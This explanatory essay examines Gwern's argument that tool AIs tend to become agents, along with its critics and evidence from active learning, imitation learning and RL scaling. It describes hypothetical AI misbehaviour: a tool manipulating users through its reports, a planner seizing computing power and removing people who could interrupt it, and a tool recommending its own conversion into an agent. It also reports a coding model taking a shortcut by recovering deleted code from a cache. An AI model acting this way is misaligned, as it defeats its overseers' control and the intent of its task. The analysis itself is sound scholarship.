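# Gwern's "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs": the argument and the evidence

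## The tool AI proposal and the essay's answer to it

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) is an essay about whether people can make advanced artificial intelligence safe by using it only for advice. Branwen, an independent writer who publishes as Gwern, argues that this arrangement would not last because people who let their systems act would outcompete those who don't. They would get more done and end up with more intelligent systems. Most earlier critics of advice-only AI had argued instead that it would be dangerous.

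The debate involves three kinds of AI. A tool AI computes and reports answers, and leaves every action to people. An agent AI carries out the actions it selects, without a person approving each one. An oracle AI is confined to answering questions, and writers usually imagine it as having the goal of answering well, which a tool does not have.

Gwern ties the difference between tools and agents to the way engineers build a system. In supervised learning, engineers give a model many examples labelled with the right answer and adjust it until its answers match. Gwern's example is a collection of chemical structures, each labelled by whether it turned out to be a useful drug. The trained model classifies new structures, and doctors decide which ones to test.

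Pretraining means training a model to predict the next piece of text in a large fixed collection, before any further training. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is whatever text comes next. OpenAI built GPT-3, its 2020 language model, this way.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system tries actions, and training adjusts it according to the reward that follows. For a program learning a video game, the reward can be the score. The program's moves also determine which situations it encounters, and so what it can learn from, whereas a pretrained model learns from data people collected beforehand.

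### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky (2012) made the best-known case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity working on AI risk. The institute expected that someone would eventually build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, and that it would act to maximise a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes. The institute therefore worked on making that formula "Friendly", or reasonably in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even for a design that a hundred experts had checked, because its builders would be risking the world on an untested theory. He thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

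Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions, one for a tool and one for an agent. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what A is, its probable results and which other actions score well, while the agent executes A.

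If programmers can separate a program's calculation from what it does with the result, they can choose what it does with the result. Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this separation. Watson, IBM's quiz program, answered aloud on *Jeopardy!* but could have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. Karnofsky concluded that people should expect AGI to work as a tool by default, and that such a tool might be helpful enough to make earlier work on Friendliness unnecessary.

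Karnofsky distinguished a tool AI from an oracle. In the discussions he had seen, an oracle was an agent in a box, with a utility function, that humans hoped to contain by force. Gwern notes that a system with the goal of answering well might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world to make it easier to predict. Karnofsky's tool has no such goal, and he called it a category error to describe the program as wanting anything.

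Gwern mistakenly dates Karnofsky's post to May 2013. *Tool AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, where the post appeared, dates it to 11 May 2012, and the post itself includes an update from September 2012.

### Doubts about safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered on 12 June 2012. According to LessWrong's summary, his main point was that a tool raises problems of specification and safety similar to an agent's. "Show the user the best plan" is easy to say in English but hard to program. The program needs a model of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to search through far more plans than it can check one by one, and a way to explain the result to a person.

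Explaining a tool's recommendations is hard. A chess engine's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions, so somebody must write a rule for what goes into the summary. If the rule favours forecasts that come true, a patient who asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease might be told that death is certain, give up and die, making the forecast accurate. Yudkowsky, who took this example from a forum reader, claimed that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, not that any particular failure was bound to happen. His claim undercuts the idea that tools make the institute's research unnecessary, but it does not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent.

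Stuart Armstrong had criticized the reliance on a summary a few weeks earlier. Karnofsky's description suggests that people would read a short list of plans and reject the monstrous ones. Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that a real plan would read more like "fund this laboratory, send this email to that politician, run this algorithm", and nobody could tell from the steps whether it ended well. People would then have to judge the plan entirely by its summary. They also couldn't learn to write better summaries by comparing several of them, because they wouldn't know what the summaries were describing.

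Armstrong did grant the tool one advantage, which is that people carrying out its plan step by step can stop when it starts to look bad. But a plan that people abandon achieves nothing, so the plans that score highest will be the ones nobody stops in time. He judged a tool slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much".

Commenters on the post pointed out that this argument depends on what P measures. If the program ranks plans by what would happen if people carried them out, nothing rewards a misleading report. If it ranks them by what will happen once people have read the report, the ranking rewards manipulation. Karnofsky plainly meant the first kind of program, but Armstrong's worst cases require the second. However, a plan nobody will follow is of little use, so leaving people's reactions to the report out of P makes it harder to define a good plan.

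Nick Bostrom argued that the danger arises earlier, during the calculation itself. In passages from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Gwern quotes in his footnotes, a programmer specifies what counts as success and leaves the software to find a solution. A sophisticated enough search will include planning the search itself, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather, and how to use the available computers. Such a plan might begin with acquiring more computing power and removing anyone who could interrupt. If the software carries out that plan, the harm comes before any report reaches a person, so Karnofsky's choice to have the software report its answer instead of acting on it no longer protects anybody.

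This argument holds only if the software can act while it searches. A program with fixed data, fixed memory and no outside connection could generate the same plan but could not carry it out. Bostrom answers that a tool versatile enough to replace a superintelligent agent may need extremely powerful internal search and planning. If so, he would rather programmers build an agent openly, so that they can see which criteria determine its output.

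Armstrong returned to the subject in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), with an argument that involves no hidden planning. He imagined asking a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the resources its controller has. Those resources include the AI itself, which is clever and may be able to improve itself, so for almost any goal the best plan is some version of turning the tool into an agent with that goal. A milder version is a plan under which people keep coming back for advice and always take it. One reader replied that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would have no reason to create an agent. Armstrong answered that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. He was right, but a person still has to accept the plan and could refuse.

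### Would anyone keep using tools?

Gwern repeats several of these worries and then asks a different question. Suppose the tool is safe. Would it be competitive? His argument runs as follows:

1. Agents are better than tools at acting. Gwern treats this as true by definition, and adds that results are what users want in the first place: a driver wants to be at the destination, and directions are a substitute.
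2. Agency also improves inference and learning. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute or how to arrange its own design will give better answers than one that cannot.
3. People who use agents will therefore outcompete people who use tools on two counts, in what their systems accomplish and in how intelligent their systems are.
4. An arrangement under which everyone builds only tools is therefore unstable. Each participant gains by abandoning it, and those who stay with it fall behind.

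The first premise was already familiar, and Gwern calls it the point people make most often. One commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 repost of the passage on tools, listed self-driving cars, autopilots and high-frequency trading programs and predicted that tools would not stay tools for long. Karnofsky had addressed a version of the argument, which he labelled the "race for power", in which people build agents to outrun their rivals. He replied that a programmer reckless enough to do so would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the sensible remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is reasonable advice about what the Singularity Institute should work on, but it doesn't show that the race won't happen.

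The second premise is the distinctive one, and Gwern used the title's slogan in connection with it in *October 2016 News* (2016), an issue of his newsletter. He was commenting on a survey of active learning, in which the system chooses which examples to have labelled. He wrote that most data is redundant and the examples a model needs are "a needle in a haystack", so a model that can pick its own examples gets better at plain prediction. He summed this up as "tool AIs want to be agent AIs", in an entry that does not discuss competition.

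If agents were better only at acting, a government that kept a tool as its adviser would lose only speed. The second premise is that agents are also better at thinking, so the government would get worse advice too. That goes directly against Karnofsky's hope that a tool would be "extraordinarily useful", including for research on making AI safe. Gwern supports the premise with a long list of techniques and a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because an agent can decline to act.

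Much of the disagreement depends on the word "action", which Gwern uses for any choice a system makes that affects its later computation, its data or its surroundings, even if the effects stay inside the computer. Karnofsky drew the line between tools and agents where the calculation ends and somebody carries out the result. A Go program that learned by reinforcement and now prints suggested moves for a human player was an agent during training by Gwern's definition, but is a tool by Karnofsky's. Karnofsky even allowed his tool a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data, such as Google queries, with more freedom later if trials went well.

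Much of what Gwern counts as agency would therefore fit inside a tool of Karnofsky's kind. To that extent, the second premise supports the claim that the best tools will make many choices of their own, which is narrower than the title suggests. The conclusion that people will give up the final decision also requires the first premise, or some choice that a tool cannot make without acting on the world.

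Gwern also contests the example of Google Maps. In a footnote he observes that Google is trying to maximise traffic and advertising revenue. He assumes that the company constantly runs A/B tests, giving different users different versions and keeping the more successful one. Drivers follow the routes, their phones send back data on the altered traffic, and the product changes again. Gwern concludes that Google Maps, though designed as a tool, has in effect evolved into an agent, and he calls it a "secret agent" because its reward is hidden. The routing program alone still fits the definition of a tool, since a driver decides whether to make each turn. But the larger system of company, software and users does the maximising, and Karnofsky's description left that system out.

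The "want" in Gwern's title is a figure of speech for this kind of outside pressure. Users prefer results to advice, and competition penalises those who hold back, so people keep converting tools into agents whether or not the software has any desires. Armstrong's 2014 title is almost the same, but the pressure he described comes from the content of the plans a tool would produce. Later writing combines the two ideas. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the commercial reason that laboratories build agents because their users want them, and adds that training an AI to be more effective tends in itself to make it behave more like an agent.

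Gwern has kept revising the essay since 2016. He added references, many from 2017 and 2018 and a few as late as 2022, and a footnote now discusses the human ratings OpenAI used in training GPT-4. Next to Bostrom's point about internal planning, he added that GPT-3 had made the danger seem less theoretical to him. The opening summary of the copy online in September 2026 also includes the sentence "And agent AIs want more agency," which is not in a 2024 copy. Gwern doesn't argue for this separately, but his first two premises apply to an agent with few powers much as they do to a tool.

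## How choosing actions can improve learning and computation

Gwern's proof that an agent can always match a tool, which he calls trivial in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is easy to state formally. Let a policy be a complete rule for what a system does in every situation, and let J(π) be the score that policy π earns on average. Write T for the set of policies open to a tool and A for the set open to an agent. An agent can do everything a tool can, including nothing beyond answering, so A contains all of T. The best score in a set cannot fall when the set grows:

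max J(π) over all π in A ≥ max J(π) over all π in T

The comparison is fair only if J is the same for the agent and the tool. An agent rewarded for advertising revenue won't necessarily give better directions than a tool rewarded for short journeys. Gwern adds two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn where acting is useless and stop doing it there, and a long enough future for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. Suppose trying a new source of data loses 50 points at first but adds one point to every later answer. A system should try the source if it has a thousand questions left to answer, but not if it has twenty. The inequality holds without these two conditions, because the best policy in A already includes the right decision about when to explore, but a real system needs them to come close to that policy.

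Training rarely finds the best policy, and a larger set of policies is harder to search, so a mediocre agent can easily lose to a good tool. Gwern admits that the extra flexibility uses up data and can require much more computing power, though he expects agents to win in the end, by a margin that grows with hardware and datasets. He also admits that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent, since "at least as high" allows a tie. The proof has no bearing on safety, because the highest-scoring policy in A may do harm that J doesn't measure. The size of the gain is what matters, and it depends on what the system gets to choose.

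### How much a learner saves by choosing its examples

The benefit of choosing actions is clearest to calculate in active learning. Suppose a drug is safe below some dose and toxic above it, and a laboratory wants to locate the cut-off to within 1% of the range. If it tests doses at random, the cut-off lies between the highest safe dose and the lowest toxic one, and narrowing that gap to 1% takes on the order of 100 tests. Binary search starts in the middle. If that dose is safe, the cut-off must be higher, so the next test goes in the middle of the upper half. Each test halves the range, and seven are enough because 2⁷ is 128. For an accuracy of 0.1%, binary search needs about ten tests and random testing about a thousand. In general, reaching an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) tests with binary search and a number proportional to 1/ε with random testing. An evenly spaced grid would do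 little better than random testing, so the reduction comes from letting each choice depend on the previous results.

The saving can also vanish. Sanjoy Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005), considered examples spread around a circle, with a straight line separating the positive from the negative. Suppose the line cuts off a slice of negative examples holding only 1% of the total. The slice could be in any of 100 non-overlapping places, and a positive label rules out only one of them. The learner has to check about half the places for an even chance of finding the slice, so the number of labels is again proportional to 1/ε. If the line divides the circle more evenly, labeling a few random examples will turn up both kinds, and binary search can then find the two boundaries. How much choosing helps therefore depends on which line is correct, which the learner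 doesn't know in advance.

A later paper, *The true sample complexity of active learning*, qualified this result by showing that choosing does help in many such cases if the learner must reach ever greater accuracy. In the circle example, finding the 1% slice takes on the order of 100 labels, but the learner has to find it only once. Binary search at the two edges can then cut the error another thousandfold with about 20 more labels, while random sampling would need around 100,000 in total. A learner that needs an error just under 1% still has to find the slice, but gains almost nothing from the binary search.

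These calculations count only the labels a learner needs. Dasgupta's binary search still starts with a pool of about 1/ε unlabelled examples, but it avoids labelling most of them. This saves a lot when each label requires a laboratory test, and much less in pretraining, which needs no human labels. Careful selection can still save computing power in pretraining, but the exponential gain is unlikely to carry over.

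Gwern also cites a result that if customers look at two queues chosen at random and join the shorter, the longest wait is much shorter than if they join one at random. Looking at three or more adds little. The result supports his point that choice is valuable, but it also suggests that a very small amount of choice can bring most of the benefit, which fits poorly with his claim that agents want more agency.

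### Choices at each level of a system

Gwern's survey of techniques starts with choices inside a single computation. A network that uses attention calculates how much to weight each part of its input, which lets a translation program draw on the relevant words of a long sentence. Training adjusts this weighting along with the rest of the network, usually using only the error in the network's predictions. Gwern was right that attention is important. The Transformer, a 2017 design that relies on it throughout, underlies GPT-3 and nearly all large language models since. But GPT-3 produces only text, so in this case choosing "actions" within the computation improved a tool AI.

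A network can also choose how long to work on a question. If its training rewards accuracy alone, it will spend as long as possible on every question, so designers penalize each extra step. Gwern notes that the right penalty depends on the price of hardware and the value of the answer. Reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, have made variable computing time routine. They write out intermediate work before answering, usually more for harder problems, and much of their training is RL on problems whose answers a program can check. This is closer to agency than attention is, since the model makes a long series of choices and the reward comes at the end, although the user still receives only an answer.

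External memory has changed more since 2016. In the early designs Gwern cites, a network had a memory bank and was trained, sometimes by RL, to read from it and write to it. Today's models more often search the web or keep notes in ordinary files. A web search sends a request to someone else's computer, so choosing what to look up is no longer purely internal, though Karnofsky would have allowed such searches.

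The next group of choices arises during training: which examples to use next, and how far to move each of the network's parameters in response to an error. The feedback is how fast the error falls, or how well the system performs at the end. In *disco rl* (2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and had a machine discover the whole learning rule. An RL rule is normally a set of equations, written by people, for changing an agent based on its experience. The team replaced the equations with a neural network called a meta-network. It started with random values, so at first the agents learned nothing useful from it. The team trained many agents in different environments, all using the meta-network as their rule, and measured how well they did. They then calculated which changes to the meta-network would have produced better agents, made those changes and repeated the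 process.

The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and some of these carried information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. The first version of the rule was discovered using 57 Atari games, but it also worked in new environments and for much larger agents. Oh and colleagues found that the discovered rules beat the best existing ones on some benchmarks and were competitive on others, and that more varied training environments produced stronger rules.

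This is good evidence that machines can improve the learning process itself, as Gwern expected. It is less clear how widely such rules will work. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) raises the open question of what happens when a rule discovered by agents learning alone is used alongside a teammate that is also learning.

An agent can also choose which data to learn from. Gwern's example is a classifier with 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat, which would do best if it could ask for more cats. The model's own uncertainty, or its improvement after a new example, can guide such choices. With language models, developers still make most of these choices themselves and in advance, for instance by filtering web pages with a smaller model that scores their quality. In RL on mathematics and programming, selection can depend more on the model's current performance.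 Developers may drop problems that a model always solves or always fails, because it cannot learn which attempts were better if they all earn the same reward. This fits Gwern's view that most data is redundant.

The last group concerns the model's design, including its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers that people fix before training. Gwern sees no difference in principle between tuning one setting and designing the entire network. Researchers tune a few settings by machine and choose the rest by hand, a process he calls "grad student descent". An automated search tries a design, measures its performance and uses the result to propose another.

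AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in May of that year, applies this method to computer programs in general. Language models propose changes to a program, automated tests score each version, and the most promising versions become the starting points for the next round. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule tasks that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and it sped up part of the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models. Laurynas Tamulevičius, a Google engineer, has since announced its general release to cloud customers. Gwern had predicted a similar service, in which customers would upload their data and a scoring function, and a network would search for the best design. AlphaEvolve depends on automated scoring, and Google DeepMind recommends it for fields where progress is easy to measure.

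### Chollet's forecast

Gwern introduces model design with a January 2019 prediction by François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a popular neural network library. Chollet suspected that in less than ten years automated search would have "entirely superseded" all the tricks researchers published between 2015 and 2019 for designing and training networks. He expected "no alchemy, just clean APIs, and quite a bit of compute."

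The deadline is January 2029, and as of December 2026 older methods such as the Transformer and PPO are still widely used. PPO is an RL rule that people designed in 2017, and *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* compares a version of it, among other methods, with DeepMind's discovered rule. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model generated complete learning rules while avoiding the standard mechanisms. After further tuning, the results were competitive on several benchmarks, which is impressive but falls short of replacing the older methods. According to the same paper, most earlier work on automating RL left the learning rule unchanged. It is also hard to say which kind of search works best, because researchers had rarely compared them, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues point out in *How Should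 We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025).

Discovering the rule still took skilled work by hand, but on the search instead of on the rule itself. Oh and colleagues had to choose the environments, decide what the meta-network would receive and produce, and find ways to make the enormous calculation feasible. They say only that automated methods "may, in the future" lead the design of RL algorithms.

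Chollet could still be right, particularly if AI systems take over much more of the research. AlphaEvolve can rewrite almost any code that a test can score, so it can search far more widely than the architecture searches of 2019, most of which combined parts from a fixed set. So far, though, automated search has mostly added to the hand-made tricks, and the words "all" and "entirely" make his prediction very hard to fulfil.

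### Is this the kind of agency that matters?

One objection to Gwern's broad use of the word "action" is that people who worry about autonomous AI aren't worried about attention mechanisms. A program that picks a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1 can't do anything else, however well it picks.

Gwern argues that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary" between an algorithm and its environment, unlike the clean division Descartes drew between mind and matter. Many layers lie between the core of a program and the outside world, and a program can do more when it can model and control more of them. He imagines a series of image classifiers. One that can focus on parts of a picture does better than one that can't. One that can also ask for particular kinds of picture does better, one that can search Google Images for them does better still, and one that learns from its users' reactions gives more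 relevant results. Each step reaches further outside the machine, and the justification is the same each time.

Gwern is right that the change is gradual, but people can still stop partway. An engineer can disconnect a classifier from the internet without deciding where the algorithm ends. That would give up whatever the outer layers add, and Gwern never estimates how much this is. He is more persuasive about methods, observing that the algorithms that learn to act can also learn to select data or manage computing time. The same should hold in reverse. RL that teaches a model to sustain a long chain of reasoning can also teach it to carry out a long series of computer commands. A company that has built an excellent reasoning tool has therefore done much of the work of building an agent, even if it didn't intend to.

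Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted that these techniques make systems more powerful, but objected that most of them are forms of self-improvement, which a tool could also have if a person approved each step. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), he proposed asking an oracle how to build a better oracle, having people make the changes, and then asking the new oracle the same question. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he suggested phrasing the question in the third person, as "How might scientists make this type of system better?" The system could then help to improve itself without knowing that the question was about itself.

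Human approval works well for model design, because new designs arrive rarely and reviewing one takes little effort compared with training the model. It also suits AlphaEvolve's scheduling method, because the search produces a program that engineers can inspect before they use it. But nobody can approve every attention weight or every adjustment to a meta-network. People can approve the mechanism once, but they then accept a great many choices they will never see. Approval is also a weaker check when people can't understand what they are approving. DeepMind's discovered rule is a neural network that relies on predictions with no assigned meaning, so engineers can test how well it works but can't check it line by line as they could a set of equations.

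Byrnes added a note in 2022 warning that his defence of oracles no longer reflected his thinking. He had explained part of the change in a 2021 post, *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, where he wrote that prediction alone would probably not be enough to reach AGI and that RL would probably be necessary. In a footnote to his original proposal, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, he had already conceded that a system without rewards might need some other mechanism to decide which parts of the world to model most accurately, and guessed that programmers could write one by hand. Gwern expects a learning system to make this kind of choice better than a programmer would.

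Even so, Byrnes did not conclude that every part of a system benefits from agency. The design he favoured in 2021 includes a model of the world that learns purely from its prediction errors, inside a larger system that uses RL to plan and act. He argued that RL has no place in the world-model because RL is for making decisions and the world-model isn't supposed to make any.

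## Learning by acting compared with learning from fixed data

Gwern gives action a larger part in learning than Byrnes does, because he thinks recorded data leaves out much of what a learner needs. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* he points out that experts avoid the worst mistakes, so records of their behaviour contain few examples of what to do after one. A model trained only on good drivers, for example, will have few examples of skids to learn from. It may do well in routine use but behave bizarrely when something unusual happens. Gwern adds that such a tool could be dangerous without being an agent, because it is stupid outside its routine.

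Gwern's example from the board game Go is the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. Strong players can foresee how the chase will end, so they rarely play out a hopeless one. A model trained on their games may therefore not learn how to respond to one. Collecting more games wouldn't help much, since hopeless ladders would be rare in those too.

Random data has a different fault, which is that it may contain no successes to learn from. If a robot arm has ten possible movements at each step and needs the right twenty in a row to pick up a cup, only one random sequence in 10²⁰ would succeed, and a dataset of random attempts would almost certainly not include it. A system that can act can try its best guess, see how close it came and improve on it, but it still needs some sign of progress. Gwern mentions the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are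 so rare that a system exploring at random "might as well not be an agent".

### AlphaGo

Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It began as a tool by his definition, learning to predict the next move in games that people had played on an online server. It then played against itself, and training made the moves that led to wins more likely. The goal was now to win rather than to predict human moves, and the program reached positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern credits self-play with raising AlphaGo from professional to superhuman strength.

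In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a successor trained without human games, beat that version 100–0. DeepMind trained a similar network on human games, which predicted human moves better than the self-taught network but lost to it.

AlphaGo also searched ahead during play, so learning by acting was not the only source of its strength. Go is also unusually well suited to this kind of learning because its rules are exact and the winner is always clear. A computer can easily play millions of games of Go, whereas nobody can practise running a hospital that way.

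### How small errors add up

An imitator's mistakes tend to compound because each one changes the situation the imitator faces next. If a self-driving car drifts left, its view of the road is one its teacher never recorded, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length. Gwern cites this result in his note on ladders.

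Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for a task with T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations the expert reaches. Its total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to:

T²ε

If the learner has the same error rate in the situations it reaches itself, the excess is at most:

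uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the first bound is 100, which means failure at every step. This can happen because ε is an average. A learner could match the expert in 99 of the 100 situations but always get the first step wrong, leave the road and never return. If the errors are spread evenly and each is irreversible, the expected loss is about 37 steps. For a learner that has practised, the bound is 1 if each mistake adds one step of loss. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as 100, in which case practice does not improve the bound.

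The practice in this result still depends on an expert. In Ross and colleagues' method, the learner acts, the expert labels each situation with the correct action, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. This method beat earlier ones at steering in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.* The learner receives no reward, so the result supports practice over watching but doesn't show that RL is better than imitation. A 1% error rate is also harder to achieve in the strange situations a learner gets itself into than on the expert's usual path.

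Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the gap between learning by watching and learning by practising is smaller than researchers had thought. They studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is also used in pretraining and penalises a learner more heavily the less probable it considered the expert's choice. The older analysis bounded the error at each step and then added up the consequences. They instead bounded the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in the run, and showed that for a given number of demonstrations this chance need not rise with the task's length, T. A departure loses the learner at most T, so the expected loss grows in proportion to T instead of T². They also proved that practice with an expert cannot improve on this without further assumptions.

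Their result requires that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly and that it uses one rule throughout the task. The expert must also always make the same choice in the same situation; if the expert varies, quadratic growth can return. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. Foster and colleagues still think practice probably helps in reality, for example through exploration. The T²ε bound therefore describes what can go wrong, and Gwern cannot use it to show that imitators will generally fail at long tasks.

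### What language models learned from fixed text

Pretraining, which is imitation on an enormous scale, gave language models far broader abilities than RL had given any earlier system. GPT-3 could translate, summarise and write simple programs after learning only to predict text. One likely reason is that the internet contains beginners' questions, bug reports and long arguments about what went wrong, as well as experts' best work, so it covers many of the situations that Gwern expected recorded data to miss.

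Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, objected to Gwern's essay in 2023. He accepted that agents would be useful and that people would build them, but he thought tools and agents would specialise, with large tools doing most of the intellectual work. He thought it was hard to beat prediction on static data as a way of turning computation into intelligence. He described GPT-3.5 as an "intelligence forklift" (a pretrained model that took 99.9% of the computation) plus a light adapter that made it a useful chatbot.

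A training stage's share of computation doesn't measure its contribution, since a stage that uses little computation can still be essential. But Barak's objection is a serious problem for Gwern's claim that agents learn better, because the most generally capable system of its time had learned nearly everything without choosing its data or acting on anything. Gwern concedes part of this in his summary, where he calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex. On that view, it makes sense to pretrain a model first and use RL afterwards.

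### How much RL teaches for its cost

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quantified the difference between learning by acting and learning from fixed data. He measured information in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, so for most of pretraining a model can learn about 3 bits from each token.

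In RL on a mathematics problem, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong. That result provides at most one bit of information, or less than 0.0001 bits per token, so pretraining provides over 30,000 times as much per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that an attempt might use a million tokens, which would make the gap a hundred times larger. The result provides a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the result provides about 0.08 bits on average.

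Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less. He added that partial credit can supply more than one bit, and that some bits are much more useful than others. Success or failure nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment hardly matters. He suspected that the real difference was in breadth. RL can take a system far beyond human ability at one task, but DeepMind found that training on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another.

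In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published later the same month, Ord compared two ways to spend more computation on a reasoning model: more RL in training, or more inference, which lets the model work longer on each answer. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed that 100 times more inference raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more RL. Ord found a similar slope in the published results for o3, the next model.

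Ord argued that scaling up RL had still been worthwhile because developers started with so little of it that a tenfold increase barely changed the total computation used in training. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already used about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total by 5.5. He concluded that developers would soon be unable to get gains from RL with little extra computation.

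The research group Epoch AI replied in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, which accepts that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models make good use of longer outputs. However, it calls the data behind the 10,000-fold figure thin, since Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, one RL method improved more than twice as fast as another. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year, which makes expensive inference a temporary problem.

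Epoch AI also notes that RL has let models do some tasks they previously could not do with any amount of inference. Those tasks matter more to Gwern's argument than the exchange rate does, because a very inefficient method is still worth using if nothing else works. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the returns to RL depend on how the starting model and the training problems interact, so a slope measured on o1, and with it the exchange rate, may not hold for another model.

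### The growing share of training after pretraining

Barak's 99.9% figure no longer describes how companies train their models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same pretrained model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and attributes 18 months of improvement entirely to training after pretraining.

The coding company Cursor has published unusually specific figures for its Composer models. It increased RL more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5, and Digital Applied, a marketing firm, reports that training after pretraining used more computation than pretraining. On the product's web page, *Composer*, Cursor attributes 85% of the computation for Composer 2.5, released in 2026, to "additional training and RL". That figure includes further pretraining on code, so the share for RL alone is smaller. A laboratory building a general model might divide its computation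 differently, because Cursor started from another company's pretrained model, Kimi K2.5, and specialises in programming, where tests can check answers automatically.

For Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), researchers gave a smaller model three different amounts of further pretraining on code, then put each version through the same RL. The versions that predicted code better earned higher rewards. This supports Barak's view that much of a system's ability comes from the pretrained model, even when the system is an agent. Cursor's next model will be larger and trained from scratch, with ten times as much total computation.

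Researchers disagree on how the best split between pretraining and RL changes as training budgets grow. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies small language models and finds that, for one with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that the best share for RL rises at first and then falls, with pretraining always taking the most. Both results support combining the two, but neither can be safely extended to the largest models.

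It is also unclear how often RL teaches a model something new rather than making it more reliable at what it could already do. One test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If RL improves its first attempt but not its best of sixteen, the model could probably have found the solution before RL. That is roughly what happened to the larger models in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. But for Composer 2, both the average and the best of several attempts improved. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions, which is what Gwern would expect from an agent that explores.

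Cursor also gets more than a pass or fail from a long attempt. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, recovers, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The final reward barely reflects the error, so Cursor inserts a hint where the error occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how it changes the model's choices. It then trains the model towards making those choices without the hint. As in the method of Ross and colleagues, the corrections are for situations the learner actually reached, but they come from the model with the hint instead of an expert. Cursor's method also weakens Ord's comparison, which assumes that an attempt yields only one bit.

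Composer 2.5 also found shortcuts by exploring. In one exercise, it had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program, and it recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. It probably would not have learned to do this from recorded examples of good programming.

### RL against supervised fine-tuning

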